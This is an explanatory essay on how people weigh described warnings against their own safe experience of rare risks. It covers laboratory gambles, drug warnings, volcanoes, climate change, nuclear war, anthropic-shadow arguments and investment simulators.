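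In 2021, Hertwig and Wulff thought that COVID-19 might make the people who lived through it more cautious, especially those whose health or finances it had damaged. The best way to test this is to look at how seriously people take a new virus and how much they will pay to prepare for one. Less worry about COVID-19 itself wouldn't prove them wrong, because vaccination and earlier infections have made the disease less dangerous for most people. But even support for preparation could fall among people who remember the pandemic well, because they resent the restrictions of 2020 or distrust the officials who imposed them.

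When prevention succeeds, public support for it can also weaken, which Hertwig and Wulff call the "curse of success." Vaccination made measles so rare in many places that few parents there have seen a case. They may conclude either that the vaccine works or that measles is nothing to fear. In the first half of 2019, 182 countries recorded 364,808 measles cases, the most since 2006. Lack of experience with the disease is one possible reason, but anti-vaccine websites and poor access to clinics are others, and their effects can't be separated using the totals alone.

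## What happens when a warning meets a safe record

People who hear a warning about a danger have often lived with it for years without harm, so they know the risk from both description and experience. The simplest way to study this is to tell people the odds and let them choose repeatedly. In an experiment Erev reports, people chose 25 times between losing 1 shekel for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They knew the odds from the start but saw no results for the first five rounds, when they took the gamble 49% of the time. After five more rounds with results, they took it 65% of the time.

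Erev calls this a reversal, but 51% is barely a preference, and the later move towards the gamble is the clearer finding. The outcomes people saw gave them no reason to move. Anyone who believed the stated odds already knew that both options had the same average loss, and that five rounds would pass without a large loss about 77% of the time. People had also been told about the large loss, whereas someone sampling from blank buttons may not know it exists. But if they relied on a handful of remembered rounds, most of them would have had no large loss to remember.

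Royal (2016), in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, found the same tendency with insurance. People took more risk when they repeatedly faced an unlikely loss than when they made a single choice about the same loss.

The description–experience gap affects how well penalties work. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, only 20% of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a certain loss of 5, which suggests that a rare, heavy fine should deter people better than a small, certain one. But people who have broken a rule several times without being fined may stop taking the heavy fine seriously. Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that frequent enforcement reduces violations more than severe punishment does.

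### Warnings that come late

Regulators sometimes discover a drug's dangers only after millions of people have taken it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx in 1999 and in 2002 added its strongest type of warning, about heart attacks. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug worldwide, yet 9% of users in one poll said they had kept taking it until their prescription ran out. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, used such cases to ask whether people pay less attention to a warning if they have already taken the risk safely.

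In one experiment, 67 students each chose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students read a warning about the loss before their first choice. The rest read it after 50 choices, with an added line saying the risk had been there from the start. Everyone saw what both buttons paid in each round, and the analysis left out the few students who saw the $15 loss. By round 51, the two groups therefore had the same information. From then on, students warned early chose the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for students warned late.

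A further experiment postponed any $15 loss until the end, so the researchers did not have to exclude anyone. The late group took more risk, at 71% compared with 46%. It also took more risk in the original version, where students saw only the results of the button they pressed, but the evidence was weaker.

The order of the information should not have mattered. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that something is true:

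odds after = odds before × strength of the warning × strength of the safe rounds

Whether the warning comes before or after the safe rounds should not change a student's estimate of the risk, because multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer in either order. Fifty safe rounds are also very weak evidence against this warning, because they would occur 95% of the time even if the warning were exactly right. Students who learned halfway through that the experimenters had kept quiet about a danger might reasonably have become more suspicious, but that suspicion should have made the late group more cautious.

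Habit explains part of the difference. The late group had mostly pressed the riskier button for 50 rounds, and people tended to repeat their recent choices. Barron and colleagues estimate that habit of one kind or another accounts for 10–30% of the difference. The rest seems to come from people giving less weight to a warning that follows safe experience.

The experiment shows that the same warning changes behaviour less when it comes late. It does not show that the late group was too reckless, because the riskier button paid 11.5 cents on average and the safe one paid 10, so students who ignored the warning could expect to earn more. The weaker effect of a late warning matters much more when the possible loss is a heart attack.

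Drug records fit this result, though they are harder to interpret. After a 1995 warning about the stomach drug cisapride, its use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. But repeat users had reason to think the drug helped them and that they tolerated it. In the experiment, everyone faced the same risk, so a safe record could not show that a particular student was less vulnerable.

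Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a "familiarity effect", found across many products, in which people who feel familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. But feeling familiar with a product is only loosely related to how much someone has used it, so a safe record doesn't fully explain the effect. People who have hardly used a product may also skip the label.

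### When more information makes a danger look safer

Barron and colleagues warned students about a loss they had not known was possible. When people already know the odds, more information can encourage them to take the risk. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) gave 89 University of Essex students almost the same gambles as in the earlier experiment on terrorism. The riskier gamble usually cost 1 penny instead of 2, but it cost 200 pennies on 0.5% of rounds.

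The gambles appeared on screen as two areas of 130 cells each, with the odds always visible underneath. Students pressed one cell per round for 200 rounds. Every second round, one group also saw a tally of the results in all 260 cells, while another saw the result of one random cell from each area. A third group got no extra information.

A tally of the riskier area had about a 48% chance of including at least one 200-pence loss, so a student in the tally group would have seen dozens of tallies with one. Yet this group chose the riskier area 34% more often than the group with no extra information, and those who saw single results chose it 39% more often. When the riskier area instead had an even chance of costing 3 pence, the extra information made little difference, so seeing more results did not simply make people bolder.

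Two more experiments, at Indiana University, gave extra information only about the riskier area and started everyone deep inside the safe one. The extra information still increased risk-taking by 16–22%, but neither experiment gave clear statistical evidence by itself. People moved towards the riskier area even in the experiment where the large loss was 300 cents, which made that area about 25% more expensive on average than in the other experiment.

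Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people respond to how often each option does better and pay too little attention to how much they can lose. In a typical tally, 129 or 130 of the cells in the riskier area cost only 1 penny. People seemed slightly more careful after a tally that included a 200-pence loss, but two or more such losses had no more effect than one. This explains why the tallies had a different effect from an early warning. Students who could already read about the large loss learned of no new danger from the tallies. They saw many more examples of the 1-penny outcome, which affected them like extra safe experience even though the tallies were descriptions.

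A public map of accidents or forest fires could have the same effect, because most places on it will show none. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, homeowners' estimates of the risk fell as the media reported where earthquakes happened and how often. The drop could also have been a sensible correction, if people had overestimated the risk before.

In the best-known version of this finding, Ben Newell and colleagues (2016) reported that people took more risks in a simulated world when they learned about disasters in all its villages instead of only their own. Their data came from two experiments with 60 participants each. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports that a preregistered replication with 242 participants did not find the effect.

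The failed replication doesn't directly contradict the Essex result, because it tested a smaller difference in information. Both of its groups already saw what happened to their neighbours, while the Essex experiment compared a full tally with no extra information. Still, if seeing many uneventful results always made people bolder, news from two more villages should have had some effect. The claim that information about rare disasters increases risk-taking now rests mainly on the Essex experiment, with weaker support from Indiana.

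Warnings can also give the risk over a longer period. A 1% chance of flooding each year amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, which is harder to dismiss. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) argues that figures like this could persuade more people to buy flood insurance. The paper leaves open whether the effect would last, since people may go back to judging the risk by their own years without a flood.

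### Comparing a familiar risk with a new one

A patient who has taken one medicine for years may have to decide whether to switch to another that she has only read about. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur studied this kind of decision by having 219 students in Konstanz choose between pairs of gambles. One group read descriptions of both gambles, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other. The description–experience gap largely disappeared in the third group.

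The researchers fitted prospect theory's weighting curve to each group's choices, using the frequencies people had actually seen. On these curves, a 10% chance counts as about 14% for people who read both descriptions and 18% for people who sampled both gambles. For the mixed group, who read about one gamble and sampled the other, it counts as about 16%, with no reliable difference between the two gambles. Tiede and colleagues conclude that people treat the two gambles alike so that they can compare them. A second experiment, with a more varied online sample, again found no reliable difference within the mixed group, but this time that group's weighting curve matched the curve for people who read both descriptions.

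Samplers overweighted rare outcomes more than readers did, the reverse of the usual gap. The researchers attribute this to how much people sampled and to the problems, most of which offered two gambles and no safe option. The mixed group sampled the most per gamble, with a median of 19 draws from the gamble they could sample, compared with 13 from each gamble for those who sampled both.

In the mixed group, the description and the experience concerned different gambles and could not contradict each other, so these results do not mean that people strike a balance between a warning and a safe record. When the two do conflict, as when a patient receives a new warning about a medicine she already takes without harm, people tend to rely on their experience. Hertwig and Wulff note that people use the description even less when the task is complicated.

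### When a safe record should count for more

People who discount a warning after a long safe record may be right to do so. The odds in these experiments were exact, but a real warning can be out of date or exaggerated, and experience is one way to find out. Suppose the stated risk of harm from a cleaning product is one in 100 per use, and a worker has used it 500 times without harm. If the label were right, the chance of 500 safe uses would be less than 1%. She can reasonably conclude that the label overstates the risk, at least for someone who uses the product as she does. But if the stated risk were one in 1,000, her record would be unsurprising, with a chance of about 61%.

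Her reasoning works only if the risk is stable and she has been exposed to it many times in relevant conditions. The rarer the harm is supposed to be, the more exposures she needs. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that, at the American syphilis rate in 2018, a person would need about 6,418 sexual partners to have an even chance of catching the disease, assuming that one contact with an infected person is enough. Someone with ten healthy partners has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the published rate is correct.

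A safe record is a reliable guide to future risk only if the risk is stable, as smoking shows. Lung cancer usually takes decades to appear, so a 25-year-old can smoke thousands of cigarettes without falling ill. That record is long, but it covers the years when hardly any smokers get the disease.

### Living beside Vesuvius

Nearly 800,000 people live in the red zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most of them have never seen an eruption. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate what a resident might conclude with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that tomorrow will be safe as:

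(safe days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2)

For someone who has lived there for 20 quiet years, or about 7,305 days, the estimated chance that the next day will also be quiet is more than 99.9%. But the same reasoning gives only about a 50% chance that the next 20 years will all be quiet. A resident who judges the danger one day at a time will always find it small, even if the danger over a lifetime is large.

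Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the rule treats every day as a separate test of the volcano. Twenty quiet years may be part of a single pause between eruptions, and conditions underground can change during that pause. The residents' record therefore meets neither condition for outweighing the volcanologists' warnings, since it is too short and the risk may not be stable.

People may also stay for reasons other than their safe record. Moving can mean leaving a job and relatives, and a resident may believe the danger is real but expect to get out in time. The important question for that resident is whether she would leave when ordered to. If the late-warning experiments apply to volcanoes, officials should warn people before they move into the zone, because the same information would have less effect after 20 quiet years. Applying experiments with 13-cent payments to volcanoes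 is a large extrapolation, but an early warning costs little more than a late one.

### Near misses

A near miss can make people more careful or less careful. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin argue that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Those who see it as a disaster that didn't happen feel safer and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. After a hurricane turns away from the coast, for example, one household may decide that forecasters exaggerate, and another may decide that the town was lucky.

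Experiments with simulated villages give some evidence on near misses. Liang and colleagues combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live over 400 rounds. One village was safe. In another, disaster struck in 1 round out of 100 and destroyed about 90% of the houses. In the third, it struck in 1 round out of 10 and destroyed about 9%. A house in either risky village therefore had a 0.9% chance of being destroyed each round. The students could read all of this on the screen.

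| What happened | Rise in share moving house, rare large disasters | Rise in share moving house, frequent small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster hit the student's house | 53 points | 45 points |
| A disaster hit neighbours but missed the student's house | 14 points | 8 points |
| A disaster hit another village | No reliable change | No reliable change |

On average, near misses made people slightly more cautious, but much less so than direct hits. The figures may overstate this caution because they include moves to another house in the same village, which did not reduce the risk. After their first direct hit, 28% of the students in the village with frequent small disasters left it, compared with 52% in the village with rare large ones. Many of those who left went to the other risky village.

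Liang and colleagues also looked at the 261 students who suffered at least three disasters. After each disaster, only about a fifth moved to the safe village, and those who moved after the earlier ones must have returned to a risky village before the next. These students do not represent everyone, because they were unusually willing to take risks, which is partly why they suffered so many disasters.

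Because the students knew the odds, a near miss in the villages gave them no information about the risk. A real near miss often does give people information, but what they should learn from it depends on why they escaped. If a flood reaches the top of a wall and the wall holds, residents have some evidence that the wall works and that floods can get that high. If a storm changes course instead, they learn nothing about whether the wall would have held.

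### When prevention hides the threat

Successful prevention also produces a safe record, as measles vaccination did. Suppose a coastal town has a sea wall, and its residents think it equally likely that, without the wall, the sea would flood the town in 10% of years or never flood it. If the threat is real, the wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 0.1%. After 30 years without a flood, residents who take the wall into account should still put the chance that the threat is real at 49%. Those who forget about the wall would put it at 4% and might refuse to pay for repairs.

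People who arrived after the town built the wall are especially likely to make this mistake, since they have never seen the sea without it. The late-warning experiments suggest that telling them about the old floods when they move in will have more effect than telling them after years of dry streets. But these experiments did not involve any protection that people could stop paying for, so they do not show how quickly support for the wall would fall.

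Residents can also object to the wall without misreading the record. They may accept that it works but think it costs too much, or that a cheaper one would do. More dry years behind the same wall will not settle that argument. Residents would learn more from towns on the same coast that have no wall, or from records of the years before their own wall was built.

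## Catastrophes nobody has experienced

Nobody has been through an all-out nuclear war or an asteroid impact that ends civilization, so people know these dangers only from description. They can't make the kind of comparison that people behind a sea wall can make with an unprotected town down the coast. In the laboratory, people who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, so we might expect the public to worry too much about such catastrophes.

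Elke Weber drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same research, some of it her own. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she tried to explain why global warming worried people so little. Most people at the time knew about it from scientists and the news.

### Why global warming didn't frighten people

In Weber's account, people protect themselves mainly because they are worried. They can come to feel at risk through harm they have suffered or through an expert's statistics, but she considers statistics the weaker influence. By 2006 global warming had done little noticeable harm in many places, so people who judged it by their own experience would give it too little weight, as they do any rare event that has not happened recently. Even farmers and fishermen, who depend on the weather, might see too little change to become alarmed. Statistics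 could not make up for this, because they were abstract and mostly concerned harm far in the future. Weber concludes that people did not act because they were not worried.

Weber supports the claim about experience with a 2004 experiment she ran with Shafir and Blais. In one problem, every card in one deck paid $9, while 90% of the cards in the other paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. People chose the certain $9 only 24% of the time after sampling the cards, compared with 72% after seeing the odds on a pie chart.

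After sampling, people did neglect the rare bad outcome, as Weber's argument requires. But the pie charts made them more cautious than the samples did, whereas Weber holds that experience makes people feel more at risk than description does. The two claims compare description with different kinds of experience. In the experiment, experience meant a run of wins with few or no failures, while Weber means experience of harm. A flood statistic can easily frighten people less than a flood would but more than thirty years without one.

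Weber recognizes the difficulty late in the article, where she notes that people overweight small described risks, according to prospect theory, but sometimes ignore them altogether. She suggests that the difference may depend on how much dread the danger arouses. Research that de Palma and colleagues review partly supports this, since people depart further from the stated odds when the outcome is emotional, such as an electric shock, than when it is a payment. That could explain why people overweight a dreaded risk, but not why they would ignore a dull one instead of weighing it roughly correctly.

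The scientists also did not describe global warming as a rare event. Prospect theory's curve for losses gives a stated 90% chance a weight of only about 77%, so the laboratory results predict too little concern among people who read that serious harm is likely. They predict too much concern only about unlikely extremes, such as the sudden climate change in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Weber thought that only the prospect of such a rapid catastrophe, along with the global scale of the harm, could frighten people. Gradual warming seemed familiar and controllable, since someone in Miami could move to Vancouver.

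### Many safe years, or none

People who have never lived through a climate disaster have lived through many ordinary summers and winters. If they judge global warming by those, they are learning from experience, and the laboratory results predict that they will neglect the danger. This is the most natural way to reconcile Weber's argument with the experiments.

The effect of never having experienced a catastrophe depends on whether a person has had no exposure to the risk or many exposures without harm. Someone who has driven for twenty years without a crash and someone who has never driven would both tell an interviewer that they had never had a crash, but only the driver has a safe record to be reassured by.

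Catastrophes differ in how much people have already been exposed to the risk. Every year in which rival countries keep nuclear weapons ready exposes people to the risk of nuclear war. A machine that nobody has switched on, or an AI system more powerful than any yet built, has not yet exposed anyone to its risks. Global warming falls in between. Greenhouse gases have been building up for generations, but much of the harm comes later, so ordinary years are as poor a guide to it as a young smoker's good health is to lung cancer.

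People's memories of ordinary years also depend on what they already believe. *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) describes a study in which Illinois farmers recalled temperatures or rainfall from the seven previous growing seasons. Farmers who believed the climate was changing remembered a trend, while those who believed it was constant remembered none. Both groups were wrong by about the same amount. Early English colonists expected Newfoundland to be mild because it lies south of London. They kept that belief despite deadly cold and failed crops, and invented increasingly complicated explanations for the weather.

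### Does extreme weather raise concern?

If concern is low because people haven't been harmed, it should rise when they are. Weber expected this, and wrote in 2006 that the lack of concern would eventually correct itself, though perhaps too late. People have since had more chance to learn from experience. As many as 71% of Americans reported extreme weather in their community in 2022, according to *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*.

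The evidence is mixed on whether personal experience of climate change increases concern about it. Weber's 2010 article cites surveys in Alaska and Florida, where people who had seen physical evidence of climate change were much more concerned and more willing to act. But people who already believe in global warming may be more likely to notice it, as the farmers' memories suggest. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs* warns that surveys based on self-reports from a single point in time cannot show that experience caused the belief. Studies that use measured temperatures avoid part of this problem, but their results also conflict.

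*Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that many of the 73 papers in one review found no effect of weather on attitudes toward climate change, especially those with the methods best suited to establishing a cause. It adds that several credible studies did find more concern after hot weather, and that some found a stronger effect among conservatives, who had more room to change their minds. Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, surveyed the same Americans three times to measure the effects of severe storms, floods, fires and hurricanes. Only fires changed people's attitudes, and the effect was small.

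Some studies of single disasters are more positive. Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz (2019), in *Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change*, found that concern rose after a hurricane. Demski, Capstick and colleagues (2016), in *Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses*, found that the British floods of 2013–14 affected how people responded to climate change. Yet Lorraine Whitmarsh (2008) found no increase in concern among flood victims. Weber suggests that these victims may not have blamed climate change. During the 2013–14 floods, by contrast, people could hear about a connection from the prime minister and the national media. So even people who experience a disaster may need a description to connect it to climate change.

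Comparisons between victims and everyone else probably miss part of the effect, because they leave out what both groups learned from the news. News of a large fire reaches people far away, as news of floods did in Gallagher's insurance data. Still, if lack of experience were the main reason for low concern, direct exposure should make a large and consistent difference, and the better studies don't find one. A single storm is also a poor sample of catastrophic warming, since a family that comes through it safely might conclude that climate change is bearable.

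### When nobody agrees on the odds

People who read descriptions of risks in the laboratory knew the exact probability of a loss, but nobody can give one for an unprecedented catastrophe. According to *Existential Risk*, a fairly typical estimate among people who have studied the question is a 10–20% total risk of existential catastrophe this century, though such figures depend heavily on subjective judgment. Could this ambiguity explain why people worry too little?

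Not knowing the odds of a catastrophe should, by itself, make people worry more about it. De Palma and colleagues note that people generally overestimate rare events when they judge the odds themselves, which adds to the overweighting. People also tend to dislike betting on unknown odds, especially when they feel they know little about the subject. The insurance experiments with ambiguous odds were consistent with this, but they drew people's attention to the danger, which news reports may fail to do.

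Ambiguity about a risk can lower concern by leaving people free to choose whom to believe. Participants in an experiment don't dispute a stated 10% chance, but in public life, Weber argues, people's values and political loyalties affect which warnings they notice and which experts they trust. A 2009 Pew Research Center poll found that 84% of scientists but only 49% of the American public thought human activity was warming the earth. About half the public had not accepted the description of the risk, so we cannot infer from their low concern how much weight people give a risk once they believe in it.

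Without an agreed probability, it is also impossible to say whether people overweight a catastrophe. Suppose someone acts as if it had a 1% chance. They give it ten times too much weight if the true chance is 0.1%, but only a tenth of the weight it should have if the true chance is 10%. Anyone who claims that the public overreacts or underreacts therefore has to defend an estimate of the risk as well as an account of how the public responds.

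### Dangers that people set aside

People may also leave a catastrophe out of their thinking entirely, as many do with small described risks when they refuse to buy insurance. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently seen seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Such people fail to consider a flood twice as high as any they remember, even if they don't underestimate how often the river floods. Similarly, a country that has coped with several epidemics may prepare well for another of the same size but not at all for a much worse one.

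For global warming, distance in time explains inaction better than low probability does. People think about distant events in abstract terms, which arouse little feeling. They also put much more weight on the difference between now and next year than on the difference between five and six years from now. The costs of cutting emissions come immediately, while most of the benefits come much later. Weber thinks that this pattern of discounting mostly restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But it does show that inaction need not come from misjudging the risk, since someone can accept the forecast and still not want to pay for emissions cuts today.

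Other worries can also reduce concern about a danger. In one experiment, Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after receiving a hypothetical forecast of a bad growing season. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Weber also found that farmers who were concerned about global warming usually took only one precaution, even when several would have protected them better.

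These explanations suit different dangers. Ordinary years and long delays partly explain low concern about global warming. For an asteroid impact, a more plausible explanation is that most people never think about the risk. In both cases, a lack of direct experience is not enough to predict whether people will worry too much or too little.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

A safe record can limit how high a risk is likely to be, even if the feared event has never happened. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is p each year and never changes. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound, look for the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

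(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 80 years ago, so the bound is 3/80, or 3.75% a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. Eighty years without nuclear war would be more likely if the risk were lower, with a chance of 45% at 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%. But the record does not rule out a risk of nearly 4% a year, which would mean about a 95% chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years. Counting days instead of years does not lower the bound, because 80 years is about 29,000 days and 3/29,000 a day is also about 3.75% a year.

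Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the Vesuvius resident's odds, turns the same record into a single estimate. It assumes that before the record begins, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each safe year then multiplies the weight on each value by 1 − p, which reduces the high values most. After n safe years, the average of p is:

∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For 80 years the answer is 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. With no record, n is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, so any new technology would have an even chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. That figure comes entirely from the starting assumption. The rule of three gives no bound when n is 0, because it would require dividing 3 by 0.

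A longer record without a catastrophe gives a tighter upper bound on its risk. *Existential Risk* argues that humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. By the rule of three, 200,000 years of survival gives an upper bound on the risk of natural extinction of 0.0015% a year, or about 0.15% a century. Getting the same bound for nuclear war would take 200,000 years of having nuclear weapons without a nuclear war.

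Both rules fail if the risk is changing, because a safe record limits only the average past risk. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 0.1% a year for 75 years and then 20% a year for the last five. The chance of getting through all 80 years without one would be 0.999^75 × 0.8^5, or about 30%. The peace would not be very surprising, even though the current risk would be more than five times the supposed upper bound. The rules could also overestimate the current risk if the most dangerous years were during the Cold War. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, so it is hard to believe the risk has been constant.

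### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record therefore understates the risk. In their example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or 9%, would have one in their past. People who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

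In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with one in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, however large P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to cause extinction, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, though evidence from beyond Earth can reduce it. According to a well-known argument, particle accelerators are safe because more energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues criticize this argument because nobody would be here to make it if the rays had destroyed the Earth.

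*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that survival is evidence of a low risk. If the chance of an eruption were 9% instead of 50%, people would survive on about 919 of the 1,000 planets instead of 550. The difference grows with time. After ten such periods, people would still be alive on about 43% of the safer planets and 0.25% of the more dangerous ones.

Thomas argues that this cancels out the bias. The chance of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of which people survived, is:

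(number of possible orders) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last term doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits the record best. That value is k/n, the recorded frequency, just as it would be if eruptions never killed anyone. Ćirković and colleagues give an equivalent formula when they extend their model to several disasters.

Thomas's argument is stronger, provided that people may treat their own existence as evidence that could have turned out otherwise. Max Tegmark and Bostrom denied this in 2005, arguing that observers will always find themselves on a planet that has escaped catastrophe. The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, since a war would probably leave survivors to record it. If the chance of survival in the volcano example were 90%, the estimate would be too low by a factor of only 1.06.

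Thomas's reply is about what a careful statistician should infer, and it doesn't make extinction more vivid. Floods lead people to buy insurance because victims and their neighbours survive them. Weber expected people to take global warming seriously eventually, once they had experienced its damage, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has argued that people neglect extreme risks because they have never experienced them. He developed the idea in a 2016 article and in a lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarizes in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. In a tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but societies can learn from experience to stop. They don't get that chance with rare global catastrophes. The public often worries more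 than experts do about unusual dangers it has recently seen, but Wiener thinks experts worry more than the public about extreme dangers that nobody has seen.

He gives three causes of this neglect. No past event brings the danger to mind. The number of possible deaths is so large that people become numb to it. And penalties don't deter those who create the risk, because they expect a bailout or because the catastrophe would wipe out the institutions involved. Only the first cause involves learning from experience. Numbness depends on the size of the harm, and weak deterrence would be a problem even if the public understood the risk perfectly.

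The evidence for the reversal is thin. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, relies on psychological work by Paul Slovic, Weber and others for the causes, but the graph in which experts become more concerned than the public is a sketch without data. Even for climate change, Weber noted in 2010 that nobody had directly compared climate scientists' concern with the public's. The surveys of dread that Weber describes are evidence against a general rule, since people placed fallout from nuclear weapons near the top of the scale, although few of them can have experienced it. Wiener also acknowledged in *Book Reviews* (2005) that Slovic, Weber and others found people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks.

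Wiener argues that the best reason to act early is that society cannot learn from a catastrophe it does not survive. This is true whatever the public thinks of the risk, so his case for precaution doesn't depend on the reversal. But the same reason applies to every conceivable catastrophe, and we can imagine more dangers as we consider less likely ones. Precautions can also create new dangers. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

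Deciding which precautions are worth the cost requires putting a value on the lives at stake, and public neglect can distort that value. Wiener's 2005 review discusses *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life lost in an extremely unlikely disaster at $50,000 because people would pay almost nothing to avoid such a disaster. The US government was using about $7 million per life for health regulations. Posner chose the low figure to show that some precautions would be worthwhile even at that value. Using it to reject a precaution would treat people's failure to think about a danger as proof that they didn't mind it.

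## Can simulated experience replace the real thing?

People can't safely learn about catastrophes by living through them, but they can use simulated experience, in which they draw outcomes one at a time from a computer model of a risk instead of reading a summary. The procedure is the same as free sampling in the laboratory, except that its purpose is to inform people. In the laboratory, people who sample only a few outcomes usually miss the rare one. A simulator can therefore teach people about rare events only if they draw far more often than they would choose to, or if its designer makes sure the rare outcome appears.

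### Investing after a simulation

*The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) introduced a "risk tool" for investors. Participants divided money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Those using the tool drew possible returns one by one, and each return appeared on a graph. The computer then drew more and more quickly until the graph showed the whole range of results. Other participants read the figures, sampled without the graph, or saw only the finished graph. Those who used the tool invested more in the risky fund, thought it less risky and felt better informed. However, the tool combined sampling with a picture of all the odds, so its effects cannot be attributed to experience alone.

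In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) point out that Kaufmann's participants drew only 14.5 returns on average before the computer took over, few enough for sampling error to matter. In their own experiments, 535 students in Zurich chose among five investments based on the same share index. The safest always paid 3.6%, and the riskiest rose and fell with the index. In the main version, 105 students read about the index's returns and chose an investment. They then drew 130 yearly returns, 30 from the index and 20 from each investment, and chose again. After sampling, 35.2% moved to a riskier investment and 16.2% to a safer one.

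Thinking about the problem twice does not explain the change. Another 48 students sampled first and then read the description. After reading it, 18.8% moved to a riskier investment and 25% to a safer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sampling also lowered the students' median estimate of the chance of losing money in a year from 35% to 25%, close to the true 23.3%. For a loss of more than 20%, the median estimate was about right before sampling, at 10% against a true figure of 9.4%, but fell to 5% afterward, about half the true chance. The average error for this large loss still shrank, from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, because the estimates were less scattered.

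Sampling error doesn't explain this. The students gave their second estimates after 30 draws from the index, and about 54% of people who draw that many times will see a loss of more than 20% at least three times. The result is worrying for anyone who hopes to use a simulator to warn people about disasters, because sampling corrected an exaggerated fear of ordinary losses but made the typical student too relaxed about large ones.

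Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, failed to reproduce the effect of the risk tool. They tested it and the other formats on 3,804 people in Britain over four studies. Participants divided a starting £100 between a stock and a deposit in each of 20 rounds. In the first study, every group, including one that used no tool, put an average of 50% to 55% of its money into the stock. The tools also did not change how risky people thought the stock was. Clearer instructions and higher pay did not change the result.

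These participants invested repeatedly and saw their results, whereas Bradbury's students made single decisions. Real returns might have outweighed the simulated ones in later investments, but they can't explain why the tools made no difference to people's first investment, before they had any results to learn from. Many participants may simply have split their money evenly.

The second of the four studies is closer to the problem of rare disasters. In each round, the stock had a 2% chance of losing about 70% of its value, which made the deposit slightly better on average. People who had read a description put 47% of their money into the stock, compared with 56% for those who had used the risk tool. Among people who had played 20 rounds before reading the description or using the tool, the figures were 40% and 48%.

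Lejarraga and colleagues conclude that the description was better at revealing the rare loss. Yet the description they quote doesn't mention a 70% loss. It gives the stock's average return and spread, and the amount £100 would be expected to grow to in the stock (£115.43) and in the deposit (£117.91). Readers may have been more cautious just because they could see that the deposit was expected to pay more. People using the simulator had to work this out from a series of returns that mostly looked good.

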